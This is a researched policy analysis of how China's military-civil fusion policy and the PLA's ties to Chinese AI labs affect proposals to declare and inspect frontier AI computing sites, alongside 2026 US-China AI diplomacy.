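# Military-civil fusion and the inspection of Chinese AI facilities

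## What it would mean to declare and inspect AI facilities

An international agreement on frontier AI would bind states to common rules on how they train the most capable AI models. No such agreement exists, but proposals for one usually borrow two tools from arms control, declarations and inspections. In a declaration, a state formally lists the sites, chips or training runs that fall under the rules. In an inspection, a site is checked by people or instruments outside the state's sole control.

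China and the United States are the two leading AI powers, so an agreement without China would miss much of what it was meant to cover. China also pursues military-civil fusion, a policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors so that technology, people and facilities serve both. If the laboratories and computing centres that inspectors want to visit also work for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, Beijing may refuse to open them. Other governments may not trust China's list of declared facilities if it leaves these sites out.

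### Why proposals start from chips and sites

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the most powerful systems of that year had taken about 10^25 FLOP to train. Later systems have taken more. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, but averages 40 percent of that in practice, would need almost 800 years to do 10^25. Ten thousand of these chips would need about a month, provided they exchange results fast enough to work as one machine. Frontier training therefore happens in large compute clusters, in which many AI chips share a fast network, and the buildings that hold them need the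 power and cooling of an industrial plant.

Chips and the sites that house them are attractive to anyone drafting an agreement because they are bulky and therefore easier to monitor. Governments can follow large shipments of chips through customs records. Infrared images can show the heat a cluster gives off, and a good measurement of the electricity going into a building allows a rough estimate of the computation done inside. Rules about data or algorithms would be much harder to check, because an engineer can copy either onto a drive.

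Finding a cluster does not show what it is used for. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs, and the runs are the harder problem. Even inspectors inside the building would probably need chips that log their own activity. Arms control offers limited help here. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Finding sarin is therefore enough to establish a breach, but finding 20,000 chips establishes only that the site is a computing centre.

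### A simple agreement, step by step

Suppose two states agree to report every training run above 10^26 FLOP and every site that could complete one within a year. One of them has a computing centre with 20,000 chips of the kind described above. At full use, the centre would reach the threshold in about 145 days, so the agreement covers it. A commercial laboratory rents four-fifths of the chips, and a naval research institute uses the rest. Sites like this, with both civilian and military users, are the main difficulty for such an agreement.

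The threshold itself reveals very little, but it determines who has to disclose anything. Negotiators have to avoid setting it so low that it covers universities and ordinary businesses, or so high that it misses dangerous runs. Any number they choose will also become outdated. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the inspection rules for chemical weapons, which have stayed largely the same since 1997, with AI capabilities, which change every six to 24 months.

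The declaration is the first step that requires the host state to give up sensitive information. The state reports the centre's location, owner, power supply, and number and type of chips. For each run above the threshold, it also reports the developer, the dates and the amount of computation. The address alone would be useful to a foreign military planner. The centre can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the laboratory's declared runs account for 2 × 10^26, the other party can infer that 5 × 10^25 went to other uses, which gives it a fair idea of how much computing the navy gets. It also has a reason to ask questions, since two years of that remainder would be enough for a run at the threshold.

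A list of chips would also be useful to foreign export-control officials. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips in mid-November 2026, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same article quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, guessing that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind". An accurate site-by-site list would let Washington check that guess, so Beijing could object to supplying one even if the PLA had never used any of the chips on it.

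Routine inspection means visits at agreed intervals to confirm what the state has declared. Wasil and colleagues describe inspectors who assess the size of a data centre and its hardware, and others who visit the developer to interview staff, audit documents and training records, and possibly review code. Inspectors on such visits learn how the operator has laid out and secured the centre, and who else uses it. In the invented case, inspectors have to count the navy's racks to confirm the figure of 20,000 chips. If the host keeps them out of that room, they can confirm only 16,000.

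Much depends on who the inspectors are. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while multilateral ones used inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time. If that pattern held, a pact between Washington and Beijing alone would probably send American officials into Chinese computing centres, the arrangement the PLA would like least. A wider treaty could use an international body, as civilian nuclear inspections do. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

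A party can request a challenge inspection when it suspects another of a breach, and the inspection can reach sites that the host never declared. If foreign analysts noticed new power lines and a large source of heat at a naval base, their government could ask to look inside. The host would then risk exposing a base that may have nothing to do with AI, and the accuser would reveal what its intelligence services had found out. States have been reluctant to use this right. They tend not to make formal challenges when a great power backs the suspected violator, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically. States would presumably be even more reluctant to challenge a great power itself.

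The usual answer to the host's fears is managed access, in which the host and the inspectors agree on limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a host may shroud sensitive equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all. At the invented centre, the operator could cover the navy's screens and labels and still let inspectors count its chips. This would hide what the navy was working on, but not its presence or the scale of its computing. A cheating host could use the same limits to hide violations, so each limit makes inspectors somewhat less confident in their findings.

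States also monitor one another remotely without asking permission, using satellites, signals intelligence and other methods known as national technical means. Wasil and colleagues extend the category to customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. These methods can show that a large computing centre exists and roughly how big it is, but they reveal much less about what it is computing. A determined state could hide the centre by putting it underground, pumping its heat into a lake, placing it inside a power plant or spreading the work over several smaller sites. Some treaties have made this monitoring easier by forbidding interference with it. In the data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, all ten such clauses and all seven bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties.

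If a foreign government already knows an AI facility's location and approximate size from satellite images, declaring them reveals less than it seems to. Declaring the names of the facility's users and how its chips are divided among them would reveal more.

### Where diplomacy stands

No agreement between the United States and China provides for any of these steps. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as closer to "setting up the table" than to one meant to produce results, and reports no major substantive agreement in the public record. Xiao (2026) complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that more than two years then passed without another round. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental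 dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, none of which concerns declaring or inspecting AI facilities. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House announced the same AI dialogue and channel under the name "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

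The plans for the dialogue are modest. Before the November meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

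Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human, AsiaOne reported. Two Chinese reports are vaguer and do not mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for AI to remain always under human control. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer report in Chinese, adds that Trump named superintelligence as a field for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. As of 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The leaders are due to meet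 next in Miami in mid-December. Inspectors at a computing centre could do little to check a promise about who approves an attack, because it concerns command procedure.

Some analysts want to keep the talks small. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to exchange technical practice without negotiating, and explicitly reject an arms-control-style deal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a gap that would hamper anything larger. It argues that unless both governments have agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". A threshold is only the first step of the simple agreement above, and the two governments have not yet discussed one in public.

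### The argument that military-civil fusion blocks an agreement

Diplomacy could move on from here, as it did in nuclear arms control. A sceptic can reply that with China it will stop short of inspection whatever the mood between the leaders, and can put the case in four premises:

1. China's frontier laboratories and state computing clusters serve the PLA to a degree that matters.
2. Declaring or inspecting them would therefore expose military secrets, or else the agreement would have to leave out sites that matter.
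3. Beijing would refuse that cost.
4. No narrower scope and no better method of inspection lowers the cost enough.

If all four hold, an agreement that depends on declaration and inspection cannot include China on terms that both Beijing and its partners would accept. More limited arrangements, such as the incident channel, would still be possible.

The words "to a degree that matters" are important because the second premise requires military work at the sites inspectors would visit, or a laboratory so closely tied to the PLA that its staff and records would reveal such work. The naval institute in the invented example has put a secret inside the developer's cluster. A PLA unit that downloads a publicly available Chinese model benefits from the country's AI industry without doing so, and even many such cases would add little support to the argument.

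The second premise also describes two ways an agreement could fail, but the third addresses only one of them. Beijing would refuse if inspection exposed its secrets. If the agreement left out the sensitive sites, Beijing might be content with it, and the refusal would have to come from Washington or other governments that found the remaining list worthless. The argument therefore also needs an assumption about how much uncertainty those governments would tolerate.

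Military secrecy has not always kept inspectors out. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. But Moscow wanted that treaty, and the inspectors had the narrow task of watching for missiles, which had to leave by the gate. A guard post outside a computing centre would achieve very little, because a trained model can leave as a file. Wasil and colleagues expect a state's tolerance for intrusive checks to vary with the tension between the parties and with how much it fears advanced AI, so a refusal from Beijing in 2026 would not settle what it would accept after a serious accident.

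The fourth premise is the most vulnerable because it rules out every possible design, so a single workable one would refute it. The obvious candidates are a civilian-only regime, which would exempt military sites from declaration and inspection, and instruments that could confirm compliance without revealing what a site is computing.

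## What military-civil fusion is, and how it differs from American practice

Researchers who went through China's laws found broad duties to help the state but no general obligation for companies to share their technology with the PLA. Mike Pence and Mike Pompeo, vice president and secretary of state in the first Trump administration, both asserted that the law obliged every company to do so. If it did, the sceptic's first premise would need little further proof. How much cooperation military-civil fusion has produced in practice is still in dispute.

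Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is a Communist Party strategy that covers infrastructure, logistics, data and wartime mobilisation as well as weapons research. Weinstein (2021) called it a "holistic approach to national development" in testimony to a US congressional commission. Because the policy is so broad, a company that takes part in it might be renting warehouses to the army or writing its targeting software.

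### From Deng to Xi

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the defence industry with the civilian economy since the end of the Mao era. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration (军民结合), which encouraged state-owned arms manufacturers to make civilian and dual-use goods as well. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) explain in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* that Deng wanted to help the civilian economy and make the defence industry more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term military-civil fusion in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, more of the help is supposed to go to the armed forces. Xi wants the PLA to draw on private companies and civilian universities, and the government has changed procurement rules so that more of them can compete for military work.

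Xi also made fusion a national strategy. According to Ho, in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?*, the government's report to the legislature mentioned fusion every year from 2014. In October 2017 the party wrote fusion into its constitution, alongside strategies for the countryside and regional development. The party's Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission steers the policy. Its members run the country's most powerful party, state and military organisations.

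*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that Xi raised the policy's status partly out of frustration that earlier reforms had stalled. Large state-owned conglomerates still dominated military contracts, and the PLA remained cut off from most of the commercial technology sector.

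### Why the phrase has faded

In the mid-2010s Chinese officials promoted fusion openly, through policy documents and trade fairs. Foreign criticism grew, and in 2019 the authorities censored the term, according to Cheung's *National Strategic Integration* (2023). The government's report to the legislature left it out the following year. Defense One (2021) described the strategy as having "gone into stealth mode", partly because of American criticism, but McFaul and colleagues call the reasons for the decline unclear.

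Some companies have begun to avoid the phrase too. The Wire China (2024) found 18 companies that had a state investment fund as a shareholder and had altered the fund's name in their reports. They either deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion" or replaced them with asterisks. The shortened name did not match any registered company in China.

China still pursues the goal behind the phrase. In 2017 Xi told the fusion commission that China needed an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力). This system would pool civilian and military resources, central and provincial, state and private, for common strategic aims. Party theorists soon described such a system as the "end goal" of fusion, according to War on the Rocks. Cheung treats it as a successor policy with wider ambitions, overseen by the same commission. He found that major Chinese outlets mentioned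 it fewer than 20 times a year, on average, between 2017 and 2021. They mentioned it 127 times in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had spoken about it to military delegates to the legislature. Xi's priorities in that speech included the use of national laboratories, and the five-year plan then in force said China would set up such laboratories in AI and other fields.

China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for stronger integrated national strategies and capabilities but does not mention fusion, according to Asia Times. On 28 August 2026 the legislature's standing committee passed a revised National Defence Mobilisation Law, which uses the same language and took effect on 1 October. Article 4 commits the state to consolidating and improving the integrated national strategic system and capabilities, according to the text in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). Those words are missing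 from the April 2026 draft hosted by NPC Observer, a site that tracks Chinese legislation, so lawmakers must have added them over the summer.

Foreign analysts therefore cannot rule out that a laboratory has a military partner just because its documents never mention fusion. A local government may use the slogan only in the hope of getting a grant.

### Two uses, military customers and state power

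Arguments about fusion often conflate whether a technology has military uses, whether a company works for the military, and whether the state could force it to. AI chips and large models have both civilian and military uses in every country, so dual use alone counts against American sites as much as Chinese ones. Finding out whether a company works for the PLA requires looking at its contracts and research partners. Whether Beijing could force a company to help depends on law and politics, and it may be able to do so even if the company has never dealt with the military.

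Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that distinguishability, meaning how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, depends on the technology's own features and, separately, on the state's control over private business and the links between civilian and military industry. When outsiders cannot tell the uses apart, they tend to prepare for the worst. Kot traces this in American export controls. From the 1990s, Washington approved sales of dual-use goods to civilian users in China and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the PLA. As it lost confidence in the distinction, it moved towards restrictions on the whole country, including the October 2022 controls on advanced chips. The thesis rests on a single case, and Washington had other reasons to tighten controls, but the logic also applies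 to declarations, because a government that no longer believes end users are civilian will put little trust in a list of civilian sites.

A military customer matters most to an inspector if its work is done in the building, but a laboratory could also sell the PLA a copy of a model to run elsewhere. State power mainly affects what could happen after the inspectors leave.

### What Chinese law requires

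As of early 2021, when Kania and Laskai wrote, no Chinese statute required companies to take part in fusion. Legislators had put such a law on their agenda in 2012 and had a draft by the autumn of 2018, but the law made little progress after that. The investor Peter Thiel claimed that an amendment to China's constitution obliged researchers to share all their work with the PLA. Kania and Laskai think he confused the state constitution with the party's, which binds only party members and lists fusion as one of many priorities.

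Companies do have duties under several other laws. The National Security Law of 2015 gives them "duties and obligations to safeguard national security" without naming a task. The National Defence Law, as revised in 2020, is more specific. Under Article 7, enterprises "shall support and participate" in national defence in accordance with the law (China Justice Observer, *Law of China on National Defense*). Under Article 56, organisations must provide "convenience or other assistance" for military training, readiness duties and operations, and this duty is not limited to wartime (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, 2020). Under Article 51, the state may requisition equipment, facilities and premises for mobilisation, but must pay fair compensation for direct losses.

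The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) probably grants the widest peacetime powers. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 5 includes military intelligence agencies among the bodies that do this work. With the required papers, their officers may enter restricted places, question people and consult files. They may also requisition communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

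The same law tells the agencies to respect human rights and stay within their powers, and it gives organisations a right to complain about abuses, though a company would be unwise to rely on that right against military intelligence. The agencies' powers exist for intelligence work. An officer could plausibly use them to get into a laboratory's user records or server room, but they would be an odd basis for ordering its engineers to spend six months training a model for the navy.

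The mobilisation law reaches further into a company's operations, though mostly in an emergency. It defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength when China's sovereignty, unity, territory, security or development interests come under threat. The legislature's standing committee normally decides whether to mobilise. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, may take the necessary measures and report to the committee at the same time.

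Under the April draft, a PLA unit would then state what it needs, and a local government would take over the facility, give the owner a receipt and, if necessary, have the facility altered to military requirements. The draft also provides for fines on companies that refuse. The final law keeps a chapter on requisition, with expropriation added to its title. Since computing centres are facilities, a frontier laboratory's cluster could presumably be requisitioned too.

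Some duties already apply in peacetime. Organisations have to complete their preparations for mobilisation, and officials survey the resources that would be available. Xu Kui, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, told the PLA Daily reporter Tong Xinyu (2026) that the revision had added a legal duty for those surveyed to supply information. Another new article commits the state to applying advanced technology to mobilisation and developing mobilisation forces in emerging fields. If the surveys count AI chips, China will be compiling for military planners much the same list that a declaration would require. The draft provides for disciplinary action against officials who leak survey data, so handing similar figures to foreigners could be awkward.

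Article 7 of China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state collect and use data closely related to mobilisation "in accordance with the law", but does not give the PLA a general right to a company's files or models. Datenna, which sells intelligence on Chinese firms, goes beyond the text when it concludes in *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) that the law removes any meaningful legal barrier between civilian companies and the state's demands for military data.

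Kania and Laskai argue that the party-state does not need a law to obtain companies' technology. If the PLA badly wanted something that a company owned, officials could get it through informal pressure, and the company would have little hope in court. So even if the statutes show that Pence was wrong to say companies must share their technology "by law," his practical worry that the military could get it may still be justified.

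### How far the policy has got

People who see fusion as near-total military access base their view on these powers and on the funding. Since 2015 Chinese authorities and investors have set up more than 35 funds for companies connected with fusion, with planned capital of about $68.5 billion. According to Asia Times, the US State Department reported in August 2025 that China uses civilian joint ventures, academic partnerships and recruitment to obtain American technology for the PLA. By June 2026 the Pentagon's list of companies it considers to be supporting the Chinese military had 188 names, including Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba says it operates independently of the military. The list is good evidence of what Washington believes, but it does not show what a listed company does for the PLA or where.

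Kania and Laskai call fusion "primarily aspirational". They cite Chinese experts who estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work, up from less than 1 percent in 2010, mostly in auxiliary roles. About 1,000 private companies held the main licence for weapons research and production in 2016, although not all defence work requires it. Companies with foreign investors could not obtain the necessary licences. Some of the investment funds may not have spent what they raised, or may have passed it back to the state-owned arms industry.

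Companies also resisted ordinary government demands. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi first withheld it, then supplied it as paper printouts. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give customer data to the central bank for a credit-scoring scheme. These cases show that a Chinese company can stall a civilian regulator for a while, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to the PLA.

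The 2 percent figure is also easy to misuse. It gives a ten-person start-up the same weight as Alibaba, whereas an agreement on frontier training would concern perhaps a dozen companies with very large clusters. If two of those companies trained models for the PLA on their own chips, the problem would be serious even if no other company in China had a military contract. The figure is also seven years old. McFaul and colleagues studied the PLA's published AI contracts from 2023 and 2024. They found that state-owned companies and defence-linked institutes still led, but that firms reporting no state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of the suppliers with at least two contracts. They could not tell whether fusion policy had caused this.

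Kania sounded more urgent two years after the brief. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), she told the congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States and might have particular impact in fields such as AI. The two positions are compatible, since a policy can disappoint across most of an economy and still succeed in the few sectors where the PLA most wants help.

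*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) gives more recent evidence of weak central control. Lin accepts that Beijing can legally compel its companies, but describes an industry that the government struggles to steer. ByteDance cut the price of one model by 99 percent in May 2024, and its rivals followed within days. More than thirty provincial governments finance competing AI companies, often against national priorities. This is a good reason to doubt that the industry acts as an arm of the state, but it does not show that the companies avoid working with the PLA. A price war could even lead them to seek military contracts, which McFaul and colleagues note can bring higher margins than civilian sales.

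Some of the restraints that Kania and Laskai described may also have weakened. They expected companies with large foreign businesses to avoid visible military work because it could hurt them abroad, but a company that the Pentagon has already listed has less to lose from such work.

On this evidence, Pence and Pompeo were wrong about the law and overstated what happens in practice. Fusion makes military work at a Chinese laboratory more likely, but sceptics still have to show which laboratories do such work and whose computers they use.

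### The American comparison

Chinese scholars also apply the term military-civil fusion to the United States, and Kania and Laskai report that Chinese leaders and experts believe the country has the highest level of fusion. American universities and companies, working with federal agencies, produced the integrated circuit, GPS and the internet. Some Chinese programmes copy American ones, such as the prize competitions run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

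The links now extend to frontier AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to a Congressional Research Service report that Asia Times summarises. The department came to use Anthropic's Claude more widely than any other frontier model, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. American forces used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. In the war with Iran, a targeting system that incorporated Claude helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to an analysis for the International Institute for Strategic Studies that Asia Times cites.

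The US government has other ties to the industry. Its testers examine some frontier models before release, which gives officials early knowledge of what a model can do but no right to use it in war. The government has also offered private developers federal land for AI data centres, some of it on Air Force bases. A commercial cluster on a base would physically be a mixed site, even if all its customers were civilians.

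Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tests how much freedom an American company has. The company refused to lift restrictions that ruled out uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Trump administration declared it a supply-chain risk and banned federal agencies from using Claude. The armed forces nevertheless kept using Claude to choose bombing targets in Iran, according to an account by the academic Michael Gregory in Asia Times.

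Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon in public, and the press covered the dispute. It is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory openly refusing the PLA on similar grounds. Kania and Laskai see the rule of law and public accountability as the part of the American model that China cannot copy. But refusing harmed the company, and the military did not immediately stop using Claude in the war. The president can also require companies to put defence orders first, under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

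The two countries' armed forces therefore differ mainly in how much they use commercial AI, and on the public record the United States may well use it more. The more fundamental difference is what a company can do when it objects. An American company can go to court, appeal to Congress or tell a newspaper. A Chinese company can delay or comply half-heartedly, but it cannot turn to an independent court, and party committees inside many technology companies give Party leaders another way to apply pressure.

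Both comparisons matter if inspections are reciprocal. Chinese inspectors at an American data centre might work near servers that handle military intelligence, and the Pentagon would object for the same reasons as the PLA. American negotiators would then want limits on access to their own sites, and could hardly deny China the same limits. They would also need a definition of a mixed site that both countries could accept. Beijing would reject a definition based on a company's legal duty to assist the state, because it would apply almost entirely to China. One based on whether armed forces use the computers would cover sites in both countries.

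This difference in kind affects how far each side can believe the other's declaration. If an American company falsely declared a military cluster as civilian, an employee, a reporter or a congressional committee might expose it, although secrecy rules would make that harder. Beijing would benefit from this extra check without having to do anything. Washington would have a much weaker check in China, so its inspectors would need to see more on site. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept stricter inspections than the United States does just because their press is less free, so the United States would probably have to open its own centres just as widely, including any on Air Force land.

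## How closely China's frontier labs are tied to the PLA

When American officials accuse China's AI industry of serving the PLA, they most often name five companies. Alibaba and Baidu are large internet groups that also rent out computing power, and their main models are Qwen and Ernie, respectively. DeepSeek, Zhipu (which makes the GLM models) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) are younger companies that concentrate on AI. All five have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

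A company like this could have several kinds of ties to the PLA, and an inspector would care more about where the military work took place than about how many ties there were. The table starts with ties that leave nothing military at a training site.

| Tie | What happens | What inspectors might come across at the training site |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The PLA runs the company's open-weight model on its own machines | Nothing military |
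| Resale | The PLA buys from an integrator, a firm that builds the model into a larger product | At most, an agreement with the integrator |
| Direct sale | The company sells the PLA a model, a service or technical support | Contracts, and staff who know what the buyer wanted |
| Shared research | Company and military researchers work on joint projects or change employers | Military data, code or research plans |
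| Shared cluster | Military work runs on the chips that the company uses for training | The military work itself |

A direct sale to the PLA can lead to military and commercial work sharing a cluster. If the PLA buys access to a model over a network instead of taking a copy, the company's servers process the military's queries, and those servers may be in the building where the company trains its models. Alibaba and Baidu could also rent chips to a military customer that did not want to use their models, Qwen and Ernie.

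The sceptic's second premise holds only if military work is done where inspectors would go, and only a shared cluster puts that work among the training chips. With direct sales and shared research, most of the secrets would be in offices and files. Inspectors might still find them by interviewing staff and reading documents, but the host could hide a file more easily than a rack of working chips.

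### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The broadest evidence on who sells AI to the PLA comes from a study by McFaul and colleagues for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They collected 2,857 PLA notices from 2023 and 2024 announcing the winners of AI-related contracts. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. Their broad definition of AI includes drones, virtual reality, logistics systems and robots as well as language models.

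Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, the researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more. The 338 included 243 companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies won the valuable ones.

| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
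| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The real totals are higher, since about a fifth of the companies' contracts and over a third of the research institutions' contracts had no published value. Even so, sums of this size are too small to pay for frontier training. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the average contract with a non-state company would pay for about four hours on the invented 20,000-chip centre described earlier. A run at the 10^26 threshold would take that centre 145 days and cost about $139 million, more than a quarter of the $535.5 million that the PLA committed in all the notices with a stated value.

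None of the five frontier developers was a leading supplier. Eleven of the top fifteen suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence links, and the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital was the only company without declared state ownership to win at least 20 contracts. Its work included a speech translation system and a decision-support system. Other leading non-state suppliers were PIESAT, which works with satellite data, and the drone maker JOUAV.

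iFlytek Digital also shows how company names can mislead. It belonged to iFlytek, a well-known speech-recognition company that now trains large language models too, until the parent reportedly sold its shares in 2021. The new owners' ultimate beneficiaries included iFlytek executives. A foreign analyst who searched the notices for the parent's name could miss the connection. The same would happen with an integrator that built Qwen into a command system and won the contract under its own name.

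The researchers did not categorise the 1,222 organisations that won only one contract, so they could also have missed a frontier developer among them. They had no access to classified contracts and believe their data almost certainly understate what the PLA buys. A company that does well in a public tender may later receive work by private invitation. The data also stop in December 2024, a few weeks before DeepSeek's R1 model made Chinese language models famous, so they are of little use for judging demand for such models since then.

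Award notices include the seller's name but only a brief description of the product. Requests for bids usually contain more detail about what the PLA wants, but McFaul and colleagues left those to a separate CSET study. Several recent requests in which the PLA names particular models have since become public through the US Congress.

### What the PLA has asked for

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November 2026. According to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the report mainly covered the use of Chinese open-weight models in American consumer products. The investigators received classified briefings, as well as documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also reviewed Chinese military purchasing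 records, which Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes in some detail.

In the earliest of these records, from October 2024, a military buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents using DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. All the models had to work on an internal military network with no internet access. In early July a buyer wanted either DeepSeek or Qwen, running locally, to help write medical records and support clinical decisions.

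The most aggressive request followed on 10 July, when the PLA specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed environment where personnel practise on computer systems. It wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees reported no case of the PLA using DeepSeek in a real operation.

These requests are good evidence that parts of the PLA want Chinese commercial models, and that some want them for command and cyber work, but they are poor evidence of a relationship with the developers. A buyer who insists on an isolated network is keeping the work off the developer's computers. The medical buyer would have accepted a model from either of two rival companies, which suggests it had no special arrangement with either.

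Airbnb told the investigators that it ran customised Qwen models for customer support on infrastructure in the United States, without paying a Chinese developer or signing a commercial agreement with one. A PLA unit can also run these models without paying the developer or signing an agreement. It may still hire an integrator to install the servers or ask the developer for help, but a request for bids does not show whether it did.

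The PLA has also used AI models from American companies that refuse to deal with it. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review, first published on 31 July, of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases in the literature.

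Many of the researchers used distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a 2025 paper, members of Unit 96941, a PLA intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing, described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks, because they considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified information. Other military researchers shrank models to fit on drones or tactical hardware, where they could work without a connection.

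Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells threat intelligence, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" built intelligence tools with models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud. The PLA's use of OpenAI's models would not show that OpenAI's data centres hold Chinese military secrets, and the same caution should apply to DeepSeek when a PLA unit downloads its model.

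Unit 96941's worry about classified information also gives the PLA a reason to avoid commercial clusters. Running a large open-weight model takes a few servers, and adapting it to military data takes far less computation than training it from scratch, so the military can do both on its own premises. It would have more reason to use a company's cluster if it wanted to train a very large model, especially while American export controls keep advanced chips scarce. The papers that Reuters reviewed concern much smaller models, but researchers would be unlikely to publish papers about a secret frontier training run.

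PLA units can download the best Chinese models only as long as companies keep publishing them. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced ones. If companies responded by keeping their weights private, PLA units that now download models would have to get them from the developers, and some of these downloads would become direct sales.

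### The visits to Zhipu

In their most serious finding about a developer, the House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, according to Prokerala. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not report what the visitors had discussed.

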